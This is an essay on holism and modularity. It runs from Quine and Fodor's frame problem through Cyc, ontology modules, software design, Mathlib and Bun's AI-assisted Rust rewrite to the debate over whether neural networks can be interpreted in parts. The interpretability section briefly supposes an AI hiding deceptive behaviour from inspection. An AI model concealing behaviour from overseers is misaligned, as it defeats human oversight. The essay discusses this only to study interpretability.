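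If ten statements together imply a prediction and the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of the ten is false. That leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of false statements. Quine extended the point to all of science, including mathematics and logic. He argued that people could keep any statement by changing enough others, and that no statement is immune from revision.

In the same essay, Quine wrote that people revising their beliefs naturally tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible. Someone who walks down Elm Street and finds no brick houses will give up the belief that there are some, along with a few related beliefs, without changing their beliefs about physics. Quine later wrote that a cluster of sentences has its own empirical meaning if it is large enough to imply something observable, and that "modest chunks suffice." Many readers thought he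 was retreating from his original claim, but Verhaegh argues that only the emphasis changed, because the original claim concerned what logic alone can settle.

Neither reading of the argument sets a minimum number of beliefs that someone has to examine. The argument is also about evidence rather than understanding. A student can learn what Newton's law states and use it to calculate orbits without first deciding which assumption to give up if a planet doesn't follow its predicted path.

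The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that scientists do have reasons to treat some assumptions as fixed. A pregnancy test result is evidence about whether a woman is pregnant only if the kit works, but according to Sober her confidence in the kit stays the same whatever the result. This seems almost right in an example with invented numbers. Suppose she starts out 30 per cent sure she is pregnant and 99 per cent sure the kit works. A working kit is right 99 per cent of the time, and a faulty one gives a random result. After a positive result, the chance that she is pregnant rises to about 97 per cent, while the chance that the kit works falls from 99 to 98.4 per cent.

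So the two beliefs are linked, as Quine held, but only weakly, like groups in a nearly decomposable system. She could ignore the effect on the kit and be wrong by less than one percentage point. The link would be stronger if several men tried kits from the same batch and all got positive results, because she would then have good reason to doubt hers.

### Fodor and the frame problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor brought holism into the study of the mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception is modular but that central thought, which decides what to believe, is not. For Fodor, the mark of a module is informational encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* explains that an encapsulated system can use considerably less information than the whole organism has. Many optical illusions show this. Two lines, for example, can still look unequal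 to someone who has just measured them and found them equal.

Decisions about what to believe have no such limit. An astronomer might learn something from botany, if someone saw the connection. Fodor added that people judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else they think, such as whether it makes their view of the world simpler. A search that found every relevant fact would not settle whether it does, because simplicity is a property of the whole set of beliefs.

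Fodor connected this with the frame problem, which began as a technical problem in artificial intelligence when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried in 1969 to describe the effects of actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example in which a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes moving an object from changing its colour.

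A programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But with M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N such rules. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need nearly 100,000.

Logicians have more or less solved this version. One solution, by Raymond Reiter, needs only about one rule for each property. The rule for blue is that an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. A thousand such rules replace the 100,000, and adding actions that have nothing to do with colour does not add more rules.

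The version that worried Fodor is about knowing which beliefs to reconsider. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and has to update its records. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved as well. A robot with a few dozen beliefs could check them all, but one with as many as a person would have to check an enormous number every time it moved an arm. Most programs of the period updated the facts that an action directly affected and left the rest as they were, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. Fodor wanted to know how the robot could tell that it had checked enough.

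Philosophers disagree about how closely this is related to the original problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophical versions only superficially related to it, while Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions and treats them as closely related.

### Finding what is relevant

One reply to Fodor is that a process can have access to everything without examining everything. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, although its index covers billions of pages. Central thought could therefore be unencapsulated and still fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the frame problem accepts this but objects that the search engine is given the two words, when the hard part is realising that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the question.

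People often miss relevant facts too. A novice chess player loses a queen despite having all the information needed to foresee it. A machine that only has to do as well as people can use rules of thumb that usually pick out what matters but are sometimes wrong. For a task like making tea, a rule that misses one relevant fact in a hundred may be good enough. Fodor answered that human mistakes do not explain how people tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones as well as they do. His demand for an explanation is fair, but it does not show that people have to sort through everything they know to do this.

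Language models now easily answer questions like the one about the spoon, so a computer can judge relevance in everyday cases. Their success doesn't show whether the process inside them has parts, so it is stronger evidence against Fodor's pessimism about machines than against holism.

Another of Fodor's arguments bears more directly on modules. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The rule that most things stay the same after an action is therefore true only for a sensible choice of properties, and Fodor asked what makes a choice sensible.

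Whether a system appears to divide into parts can depend on the variables used to describe it. Suppose a machine has two dials that can be turned independently, and an engineer records only the sum and difference of their settings. Turning either dial changes both numbers, so the machine looks inseparable, though recording each dial's setting would show that it isn't. When every variable seems to depend on every other, the system may be inseparable, or the variables may be poorly chosen.

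People have built large knowledge bases and software systems without first settling whether knowledge is holistic, and several of these systems are big enough to be informative. One successful modular system would be enough to refute the claim that no large body of knowledge can be modular. Like Wikipedia, though, these systems are weak evidence about systems that nobody designed, and their builders abandoned many designs that failed. They are most useful for showing what builders had to do to keep the parts separate and how well the separation lasted as the systems grew.

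### Cyc's local contexts

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in formal logic so that a computer could reason with it. His team entered statements, such as that people stay dead after they die, largely by hand. At first they tried to keep all the statements consistent with each other, but this became harder as the collection grew.

Consistency matters because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the collection contains both "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires". The first statement implies that either Dracula is a vampire or the Moon is made of cheese. Since there are no vampires, Dracula is not one, so the Moon is made of cheese. In a single shared collection, one unnoticed conflict among millions of statements therefore makes every statement provable. This is a more extreme dependence between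 statements than any Quine described.

Cyc's builders dealt with this by dividing the collection into microtheories. Each microtheory covers a context, such as a novel, a historical period or a branch of physics, and its statements have to agree only with one another and with those it inherits from more general contexts. Dracula can be a vampire in the microtheory for Bram Stoker's novel even though vampires do not exist in the one for the modern world. The novel's microtheory can still inherit the fact that London is in England. Cyc answers a question using only the statements in a chosen microtheory and those it inherits.

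According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc contains about 30 million statements, which took some 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to produce. The statements are divided among thousands of microtheories. Cyc is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a large body of knowledge has to be consistent throughout before anyone can reason with any of it.

With microtheories, however, Fodor's problem becomes one of choosing the right context for each question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had warned that this choice could lead to a regress. If a program can recognise a context only by its relevant features, and can tell which features are relevant only from a broader context, it needs a still broader context to recognise that one. Lenat later proposed describing contexts along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic. A search can use these descriptions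 to find contexts, but a question can still need facts from contexts that nobody thought to connect.

Cyc never became the generally intelligent system that Lenat hoped for, but the record doesn't show that dividing its knowledge into parts was the cause. Writing rules by hand is slow, much of common sense is hard to put into words, and reasoning over long chains of rules takes a lot of computing time. Any of these could have held Cyc back even if its knowledge divided perfectly. Most of the system is private, so there are few independent tests of it, and outsiders can't easily check how often an answer went wrong because the needed fact was in another microtheory.

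### When a part can be understood alone

Other builders of knowledge bases have a more exact test of separateness. An ontology, in computer science, is a set of logical statements that define the terms of a subject. Suppose that a set of statements B covers some terms, and someone adds further statements E that may introduce new ones. The larger set is a conservative extension of B if it implies nothing new in B's own vocabulary. In symbols, for every statement α that uses only the terms of B,

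if B and E together imply α, then B alone implies α.

Anyone who cares only about B's terms can then ignore E completely, with no loss. For example, let B be these three statements:

1. Asthma is a lung disease.
2. Viral pneumonia is a lung disease.
3. Viral pneumonia is an infectious disease.

A hospital adds a fourth:

4. Every lung disease is a Ward 7 condition.

It now follows that asthma is a Ward 7 condition, but "Ward 7 condition" is a new term. Nothing new follows about how asthma, pneumonia, lung diseases and infectious diseases relate to one another, so the extension is conservative. In any situation where the first three statements are true, we can let the Ward 7 conditions be exactly the lung diseases. The fourth statement is then true as well, so it cannot exclude any situation that the first three allow.

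Then an administrator adds a fifth:

5. Every Ward 7 condition is an infectious disease.

Together, the last two statements imply that every lung disease is infectious, and so that asthma is infectious. Each mentions Ward 7 and, on its own, could look like a remark about how the hospital is organised. Because together they change what follows about asthma, the extension is no longer conservative, and someone who read only the original three statements would miss the change.

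The same idea works for extracting a module from an existing ontology. A module for a set of terms is a subset of the ontology's statements that implies everything the whole ontology implies about those terms. Finding the smallest module is hard, and for the most expressive of the usual logical languages, no program can decide in every case whether an extension is conservative. In 2007 Bernardo Cuenca Grau and colleagues proposed a quick test that may keep more statements than necessary but never leaves out one that is needed. It leaves out any statement that would be trivially true if nothing fell under the terms outside the module.

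Applied to asthma in the five-statement example, the test puts the first statement in the module because it would be false if there were no lung diseases, and "lung disease" becomes one of the module's terms. The fourth goes in for the same reason and adds "Ward 7 condition" to the terms, so the fifth has to go in too. The second and third would be trivially true if viral pneumonia did not exist, so the test leaves them out. These three statements are enough to work out everything that the five imply about asthma.

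Cuenca Grau and colleagues extracted a module for every single term in several ontologies. SNOMED CT is a terminology for health records, the NCI Thesaurus covers cancer research, and GALEN describes anatomy and clinical procedures:

| Ontology | Terms | Average module | Largest module |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | 255,318 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| NCI Thesaurus | 27,772 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| GALEN, small version | 2,749 | 1.7% | 10% |
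| GALEN, full version | 24,089 | 3.5% | 29.8% |

For SNOMED CT, the average is about 130 terms out of a quarter of a million. An older tool, which kept adding whatever was connected to the chosen term, returned the whole of SNOMED CT every time. So even when every item in a network can be reached from every other, a given question may depend on only a tiny part of the network.

Not every ontology divides into small modules. GALEN's largest module contains almost a third of the ontology. GALEN also has many more cross-references in both directions, for example between organs and the processes that occur in them. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since SNOMED CT is ten times as big as GALEN.

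These measurements are a more precise reply to the holist than Cyc is, but only for what the ontologies contain. Most of SNOMED CT consists of definitions that place a term under broader ones. A doctor deciding whether a cough is pneumonia also uses the patient's age, the season and which infections are spreading at the local school, and no module of definitions covers that. Quine's point was about this kind of judgement, in which somebody has to decide which beliefs to change when new evidence arrives.

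### Hiding decisions in software

Software engineers have to change their systems constantly, so they have thought a lot about how to keep a change in one part from requiring changes in others. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing the same small program. The program takes lines of text, makes every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. Given "cold dark night", it also lists "dark night cold" and "night cold dark".

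Most programmers of the time would have given each step its own part: read the lines, make the shifted versions, sort them, print them. All these parts work directly on the same tables in the computer's memory. Parnas proposed giving each part a design decision to hide. One part alone knows how the program stores lines, and the others ask it for, say, the third letter of the second word of line 40. Parnas then listed decisions that somebody might later want to change:

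| Decision to change | Parts affected when divided by steps | Parts affected when divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four letters into each memory word | All | Line storage |
| Using an index of shifted lines instead of writing them out | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

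In the version divided by steps, a programmer has to know something about all the parts that run before the printing part to understand it, because their methods explain why the tables look as they do. Parnas concluded that this version can be understood only as a whole. Parnas thought this was not true of the other version, but called that a subjective judgement.

Parnas noted that the two versions could nevertheless use the same data and methods, and might be identical once translated into machine instructions. He recommended merging the parts during translation, because constant requests from one part to another would slow the program down. The modules might then exist only in the text that programmers read. Someone who had only the running program could fail to find any boundaries in it, even though a good modular description exists.

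Choosing what to hide is also difficult, even for an expert. Looking back at the design he recommended, Parnas found that one interface, meant as an example of a short one, specified too much. It required the part that makes the shifted lines to deliver them in a particular order, which no other part needed. This requirement would have ruled out later producing the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

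### Linux and Mozilla

Parnas's program was small enough for a student project. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, measured how far a change could spread in two large ones, the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser. They recorded which source files depended directly on which others and then followed the chains. If file A uses B and B uses C, a change to C might make it necessary to change A. The propagation cost is the average share of all files that a change to one file could reach in this way, counting the file itself. With n files, it is

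propagation cost = (number of pairs in which a change to one file could reach the other) / n².

An example with four files shows how the arrangement of links matters. If A uses B, B uses C and C uses D, a change to D can affect all four files, a change to C three, a change to B two, and a change to A only A. That makes 10 of the 16 possible pairs of changed and affected files, or 63 per cent. If A uses B, C and D directly and they don't use one another, there are still three direct links, but only 7 of the 16 pairs, or 44 per cent.

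Mozilla began as a commercial product, the Netscape browser, and its code became public in 1998. The propagation cost of that first public version was about 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a version of Linux. Each program had around 1,700 files, so a change could reach about 290 files in Mozilla and about 90 in Linux. Later that year, Mozilla's developers reorganised the code to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3 per cent, lower than that of Linux.

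The two programs are hard to compare because a browser and an operating system do different jobs, and different kinds of organisation built them. A better comparison is between Mozilla before and after its redesign, since it remained a web browser throughout. Within months, its developers removed most of the paths by which a change in one part could affect another. Displaying web pages therefore didn't require the tangle, which came from how people had written the browser.

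Propagation cost counts the changes that could spread, but most changes to a file don't affect everything that uses it. A programmer who speeds up a sorting routine without altering its results need not touch any other file. The measure also treats all links alike, whether a file relies on one simple fact about another or on dozens of details. It is evidence of how many files a programmer might have to look at, but not of how well anyone understands them.

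### Rewriting Bun

Software has also become a test of how far people can get by working on separate parts when no one reads the whole. Bun, a program that runs code in JavaScript, the language of web pages, was written mostly in the programming language Zig until 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, translated 535,496 lines of it into Rust in 11 days in May, supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, but the translated code is in wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from the project inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

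Before the translation started, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Claude also traced how the whole program uses its stored data and made a table of how long each piece has to stay in memory. These two documents served as interfaces, so one copy of Claude could translate a file without reading the other 1,447. Two other copies then checked the translation, and a fourth made the corrections.

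Dividing the program was harder than that suggests. Zig had compiled all of Bun as a single unit, so two parts could depend on each other. Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 units that the compiler could handle separately, and Rust does not allow circular dependencies between such units. An attempt to remove these dependencies in advance had left too many, so Claude had to work out where the code causing them should go and move it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies of Claude then worked through unit by unit.

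Some mistakes involved facts from elsewhere in the program. In one case, the translated code released a piece of memory at the end of a step while a library that Bun uses still held its address. The code compiled and looked reasonable. A reviewing copy found the mistake by using a fact about the library that fits in one sentence: the library keeps using the address until its next cycle. In another case, a translated file contained a temporary limit of 64 where the original used a figure that varied from place to place. Nobody replaced it in time, and large projects ran out of room for file names.

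A test suite checked the whole program by making more than a million comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

Translating a program almost line by line, while keeping its original design, requires less understanding than most work on a program. Nobody had to explain why Bun is structured as it is, and the tests could catch an error even if nobody understood its cause. The rewrite is good evidence that a team with short shared documents and thorough tests of the result can make a very large change piece by piece, but weaker evidence that each piece can be understood on its own.

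### A library of checked mathematics

People record what depends on what more carefully in mathematics than in any other body of knowledge, and computers can now list the dependencies. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer checks, and Mathlib is its main library. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the library as it stood on 2 February. Mathlib then had 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items in 7,563 files, with 8.4 million direct links from an item to something it uses.

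Each item therefore uses about 27 others on average, or roughly one in 11,000. That fits Simon's guess that most things have little to do with most other things. But most links cross the boundaries that people drew. Only 9.6 per cent stay within a file, though this is still hundreds of times more than if the links led to random items, since a file holds about 40 items on average. And 50.9 per cent lead from one family of names to another, such as from topology to algebra. When Li and colleagues grouped the items by their links instead, the groups matched the families of names only loosely.

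The files of Mathlib are poor modules by the standard of near-decomposability, because far more links cross their boundaries than stay inside. Yet mathematicians can easily use Mathlib's theorems one at a time. Someone who applies a theorem about prime numbers needs to know its statement but doesn't have to read its proof, which might be hundreds of lines long. The statement is the theorem's interface, and Lean guarantees that it is reliable.

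Li and colleagues separated the links on this basis. About 44 per cent come only from proofs, 8 per cent only from statements, and 48 per cent from both. A reader who wants to know what a theorem states, and trusts the computer's check of its proof, can ignore the links that come only from proofs. How separable the parts are therefore depends on how much a user has to know about each linked item, as well as on the number of links. For example, more than 69,000 items use the rule that everything equals itself, which makes it the second most used item in the library, but a user can learn it immediately.

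The Lean compiler adds 74 per cent of the links automatically, and the people who write the proofs do not see them. When a mathematician writes a + 0 = a, the compiler fills in which kind of addition and which zero the formula refers to. These details connect almost every part of the library to the same few basic definitions, much as most articles in an encyclopedia rely on the same common words.

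Mathlib's files also import much more than they need. To use anything from a file, an author imports the whole file and everything it makes available from other files. The median file uses 1.6 per cent of what it imports. Mathlib's maintainers could in principle replace these imports with much narrower ones, and Lean introduced a finer system of imports in November 2025. Li and colleagues' figures come from a period when most files did not yet use it.

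Definitions are harder to isolate than theorems because they build on one another, typically to a depth of seven levels and at most 60. Mathematicians seldom trace all the levels. Someone who works with real numbers relies on the rules for adding, multiplying and comparing them, and can ignore how the library constructs them from fractions. This works because mathematicians have spent a long time finding properties that determine what they need to know about an object.

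The links also leave out much of what helps people understand mathematics. Li and colleagues mention motivating ideas, instructive counterexamples and analogies between fields, none of which Lean requires. A proof may formally depend on only five short statements and still confuse a student who has never seen why the more obvious approach fails.

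## The dispute over whether large neural networks can be understood in parts

The largest language models hold far more information than Cyc or Mathlib, and nobody wrote any of it for people to read. Researchers disagree about whether people can understand such a model one part at a time. They disagree partly about size, which experiments can roughly measure.

### How much a large network can store

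Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much small language models can store by training them on random data (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Each example was a sequence of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), and a sequence carries 704 bits.

A network that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so recording the right one takes 11 bits. If training raises the right token's probability to 1/2, recording it takes only one bit, so the network has stored the other ten. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the sequences. Because the sequences were random, they had no patterns to learn, and every bit saved had to come from memorization.

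As they used more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, or weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Most of the networks held about 3.5 to 4 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits of computer memory instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. That is about 4,500 times the size of the best compressed version of enwik9. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested publicly downloadable models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

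The figure of 3.6 trillion is only a rough ceiling. The random-data networks had at most 20 million parameters, so the estimate extends their trend by a factor of at least 50,000. Training may also fail to find the best use of the weights, so the true limit could be higher. But in other experiments, networks stored less. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after networks had seen each fact 1,000 times, and 0.7 bits after the researchers rounded each parameter to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels. Ordinary text, unlike random data, also has patterns that networks can learn. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on more text than they could memorise, the networks stored less about individual examples and learned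 more that applied to new text.

Some of what a large model stores is probably a very long list of separate facts. Li assembled 1,400 questions, about 400 of them generated by GPT-5 and most of the rest drawn from public databases. They range from common knowledge to obscure facts such as the year a little-known museum opened. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits of information, which reasoning cannot supply. Across 93 models, the share of correct answers rose by a similar amount with each doubling in size. Newer models answered no more of the questions correctly than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning.

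A list of unrelated facts can be enormous and still easy to understand, like a shoebox of receipts. But Li tested the models only by asking them questions, so the results don't show how the weights store the facts or whether the skills that use those facts divide into parts.

### The view that opacity is inevitable

Some people think that any learned system as capable as a large neural network had to be opaque, because the world is complicated and the system has to reflect that. Participants in a LessWrong discussion in August 2025 gave several reasons, including a historical one. In the 1990s, programs that learned numerical weights from data began to outperform hand-written rules at tasks such as recognising speech. Telling one word from another requires weighing many uncertain clues at once, and programs that do this well tend to consist of large tables of numbers.

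Another participant used Legg's theorem to argue that AI will become harder to interpret as it improves. But the theorem bounds only a predictor's total length, not how much of it a person must read at once.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out a possibility that the pessimists had skipped. Nobody expected to write down every fact about the world by hand, but researchers might have hoped for a learning method that stores each concept in the same known format. People would then know how to read any given record, even if there were a billion of them. Nobody has shown that such a method is impossible, or built one that learns as well as a neural network.

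Some participants would accept an opaque world-model if they could read the part of the system that holds its goals. Reading only that part would be a much smaller task than understanding the whole system, but this approach assumes that the goals form a module.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes a related view that explanations grow with a system's complexity until they are useless. Potts answers that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of organisms, even though nobody designed them, whereas networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can record every number in a network and rerun it exactly. But Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to their microprocessor, and standard methods still failed to reveal its design.

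### The view that mechanisms are the wrong level

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts do and how they interact. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that this is the wrong level at which to study networks. They compare networks to the weather and the brain, which also have huge numbers of components with many weak, nonlinear links. Meteorologists, for example, predict storms without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons (a network's basic units), such as a pattern that corresponds to honesty, and strengthening or weakening those patterns directly.

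They also cite the models' size. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but people can work only with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably replace it.

This is a good reason not to expect a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but it may still be possible to understand a model in parts. A reader who wants to know about ethanol needs only one Wikipedia article, even though nobody can fit all of Wikipedia into a paragraph.

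The objection about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's size may go towards handling situations that no simple rule covers, and an explanation of the main patterns leaves these out. A model is also most likely to do something dangerous in these situations. A manual can list exceptions next to each rule, but somebody has to find them first. Studying high-level patterns doesn't avoid the problem, because a summary of many neurons also omits details.

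The comparison with the weather also has a weakness. Averages describe air well because its molecules are interchangeable, but a network's neurons are not. Researchers have to find the pattern for honesty, which is one particular combination of activity among a vast number of possible ones.

In the same essay, published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much as before when someone removes entire layers. They conclude that we learn less from individual components than from the organisation between them. Alternatively, several parts may be able to do the same job, or the missing part may matter only for other tasks. Disabling any one of nearly half the transistors in the Atari chip had no effect on the three games, yet engineers understand that chip part by part.

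A related argument appeals to computational irreducibility. The quickest way to find out what a complex AI agent will do in a new environment may be to run it there, however much anyone knows about its weights. This could well be true of long interactions, but the argument is about forecasting. A researcher explaining an answer a model has already given can record every step of the calculation and doesn't need a shortcut. Even irreducible systems can allow limited forecasts, as the coarse-grained automata did.

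### The view that people can read the structure piece by piece

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding networks in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a personal post from December 2025. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's inner state as it runs, can quickly expose assumptions the programmer didn't know were wrong.

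Gao's main evidence is that explanations have become smaller. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Each head had 64 channels, so the explanation covered over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team trained new networks to make this possible, so the improvement comes partly from the networks and partly from the methods. Neurons chosen at random from these networks were generally much harder to interpret than those in the explained circuits. According to Gao, every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests researchers could devise.

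A commenter on the post raised a more basic difficulty. Someone who reads only the part of a network relevant to a question can't be certain of the answer unless they also know that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, and that requires knowing about everything else. Builders of ontologies can sometimes avoid this problem because a test on the statements can guarantee that the rest of the ontology adds nothing about the chosen terms, but there is no such guarantee for networks.

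The commenter added that this is a problem in practice because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. For example, suppose part A adds 5 points to the correct answer's score, and part B adds 4 points, but only when A is disabled. Disabling A then lowers the score by just 1 point, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that A hardly matters.

People seldom need certainty. For example, they use Wikipedia articles without checking whether other articles contradict them. But ruling out hidden deception in an AI system requires much stronger assurance, so the commenter's objection is most serious there.

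*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a complete account of a network, down to the last neuron, is unlikely. It defends a more modest hope, based on a separation of scales. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without studying the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as stiffness. These quantities are the crystals' interface, in the sense used for modules. If networks are similar, only a handful of high-level behaviours might be at work for each token, and checking whether deception is one of them could take little effort.

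The post calls this a plausible story and doesn't put the chance of any version above 50 per cent. That is enough to answer people who think interpretability can't work at all, which is the post's aim. One of their arguments, drawn from cryptography, is that a network could in principle hide a behaviour so well that no feasible inspection would find it. The post accepts that this is possible, but argues that training produces only algorithms that can be learned gradually, and that these are unlikely to be so well hidden. It is uncertain whether that remains true of an AI that is trying to hide something.

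Specialists vary in their confidence. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, though Goodfire, as an interpretability company, has a stake in the matter. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that one of the field's founders, who works at Google DeepMind, now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

### Building a separate, readable model

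Ruthenis's plan avoids the weights of existing networks altogether. It would produce a readable world-model separately, and people would use that model to find solutions to problems such as making AI safe. *Research Agenda* divides the work into three tasks:

- learning a high-level concept from many examples of its low-level parts, such as a cell from its molecules;
- recognising a familiar concept when its low-level parts change, as when a moving shape in a cellular automaton passes from one set of cells to another;
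- dividing raw data into suitable examples.

The last task is difficult because a program needs examples to learn a concept but needs the concept to recognise the examples. In September 2025, Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve this, but thought the whole plan might take three to five years.

Earlier attempts to make computers learn in readable symbols mostly failed. Ruthenis blames the search method, because it is hard to move from one symbolic structure to a slightly better one, while a network can improve through small changes to its weights. Only the finished model has to be symbolic, so a different kind of process could find it.

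Wyeth objected that this would require a revolution in program induction, which tries to get computers to write programs that explain data. Ruthenis replied that before cars existed, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. Wyeth answered that program induction researchers already use neural networks and hierarchical representations, and asked what the radically different approach was. Ruthenis answered privately. The horse example shows that a new approach can succeed where an old field is stuck, but it gives no reason to think that Ruthenis has one.

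Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that a good world-model needs an agent's interests to guide it. Someone could learn endless facts about the world, such as how the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on the sheep's diet, and only someone who wants something has a reason to study one question over another. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the data, and that a world-model can leave many things out until someone needs them. For example, a person can imagine a triangular light bulb without having already stored the idea. This is a good answer for new combinations of known concepts, but not for questions like how a sheep's diet affects wool, which somebody would have to answer by experiment.

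Another proposal, from December 2025, shows how hard it is to get modules by compression. Its inventor called the goal modular induction and began with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. If the same arrangement of live cells appears in many places, a program can store it once as a prototype and list its positions. Prototypes can contain smaller prototypes, so the shortest file of this kind might well be a hierarchy of recognisable shapes.

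This works only for exact repeats, and no two oak trees match atom for atom. The inventor therefore tried allowing each instance to differ from its prototype at a cost. Apart from the cost of recording positions, a concept with prototype P and instances I₁ to Iₙ costs

K(P) + K(I₁ | P) + … + K(Iₙ | P),

where K(I | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces I when given P. An oak tree should then be cheap to describe from a typical oak tree. But the search can simply choose the entire world as its only prototype and its only instance. The cost is then

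K(world) + K(world | world) ≈ K(world).

K(world) is the length of the shortest program for the world. Dividing the world into several concepts can't reduce the total length below this, except by a negligible amount, because the separate programs would together form a program for the world.

The inventor next limited the length of each definition but allowed definitions to use simpler ones, so that complicated things had to be built up in levels. This rule has a loophole, because a few short definitions can together make an interpreter for a programming language, and its input can then be one long program for the whole world. The inventor found no sure way to close the loophole and suggested trying a different approach.

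This is a problem for Ruthenis's expectation that the shortest description of the world would also be well organised. A short program may contain many reusable functions, as ordinary software does. But requiring the program to be short doesn't limit how much of the rest of it a reader has to know to understand one function, so anyone who wants modules probably has to make them a separate requirement.

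### Testing the comparison with an encyclopedia

Wikipedia's readers are helped by article titles, a search engine that indexes the words, and writers who tried to be clear. A neural network has none of these aids when training ends.

Researchers can add some of it afterwards. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures, and people can search them in ordinary language. Neuronpedia, a public website, has similar entries for features, patterns in a network's activity that seem to represent recognisable properties of the text. For example, GPT-4o mini labelled one feature in the small model Pythia-70M "references to cleanliness or cleanliness-related concepts". The entry also lists similar features,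 like the cross-references at the end of an encyclopedia article.

So a network's lack of labels and an index is not a permanent obstacle. But the labels are less reliable than an encyclopedia's titles, because a neuron's label is a guess based on examples, whereas an author writes an article to fit its title. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a case in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used sentences from another dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence.

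Even a correct label may describe only when a part is active. Knowing that a feature responds to mentions of cleanliness is useful, but it doesn't explain what the network does with that information. Similarly, some of the chip's transistors tracked the brightness of the screen without helping to set it.

Unlike an encyclopedia, a network also uses the facts it stores to write, calculate and plan, so it resembles an encyclopedia together with the software that answers questions from it. The encyclopedia comparison is most plausible for the isolated facts that Li measured. A network's skills are better compared to a large program such as Mozilla, whose developers had to reorganise its code before its parts were reasonably independent.

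### Findings that would count against each view

Several of these arguments conflate the length of a complete explanation with the amount a person must read to answer one question. Researchers would have to measure the two separately. Wikipedia has grown to millions of articles, but most reading sessions still consist of one page. If explanations of networks were similar, a manual for a better model would be longer, but a person would still read about the same amount to answer a typical question.

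| View | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
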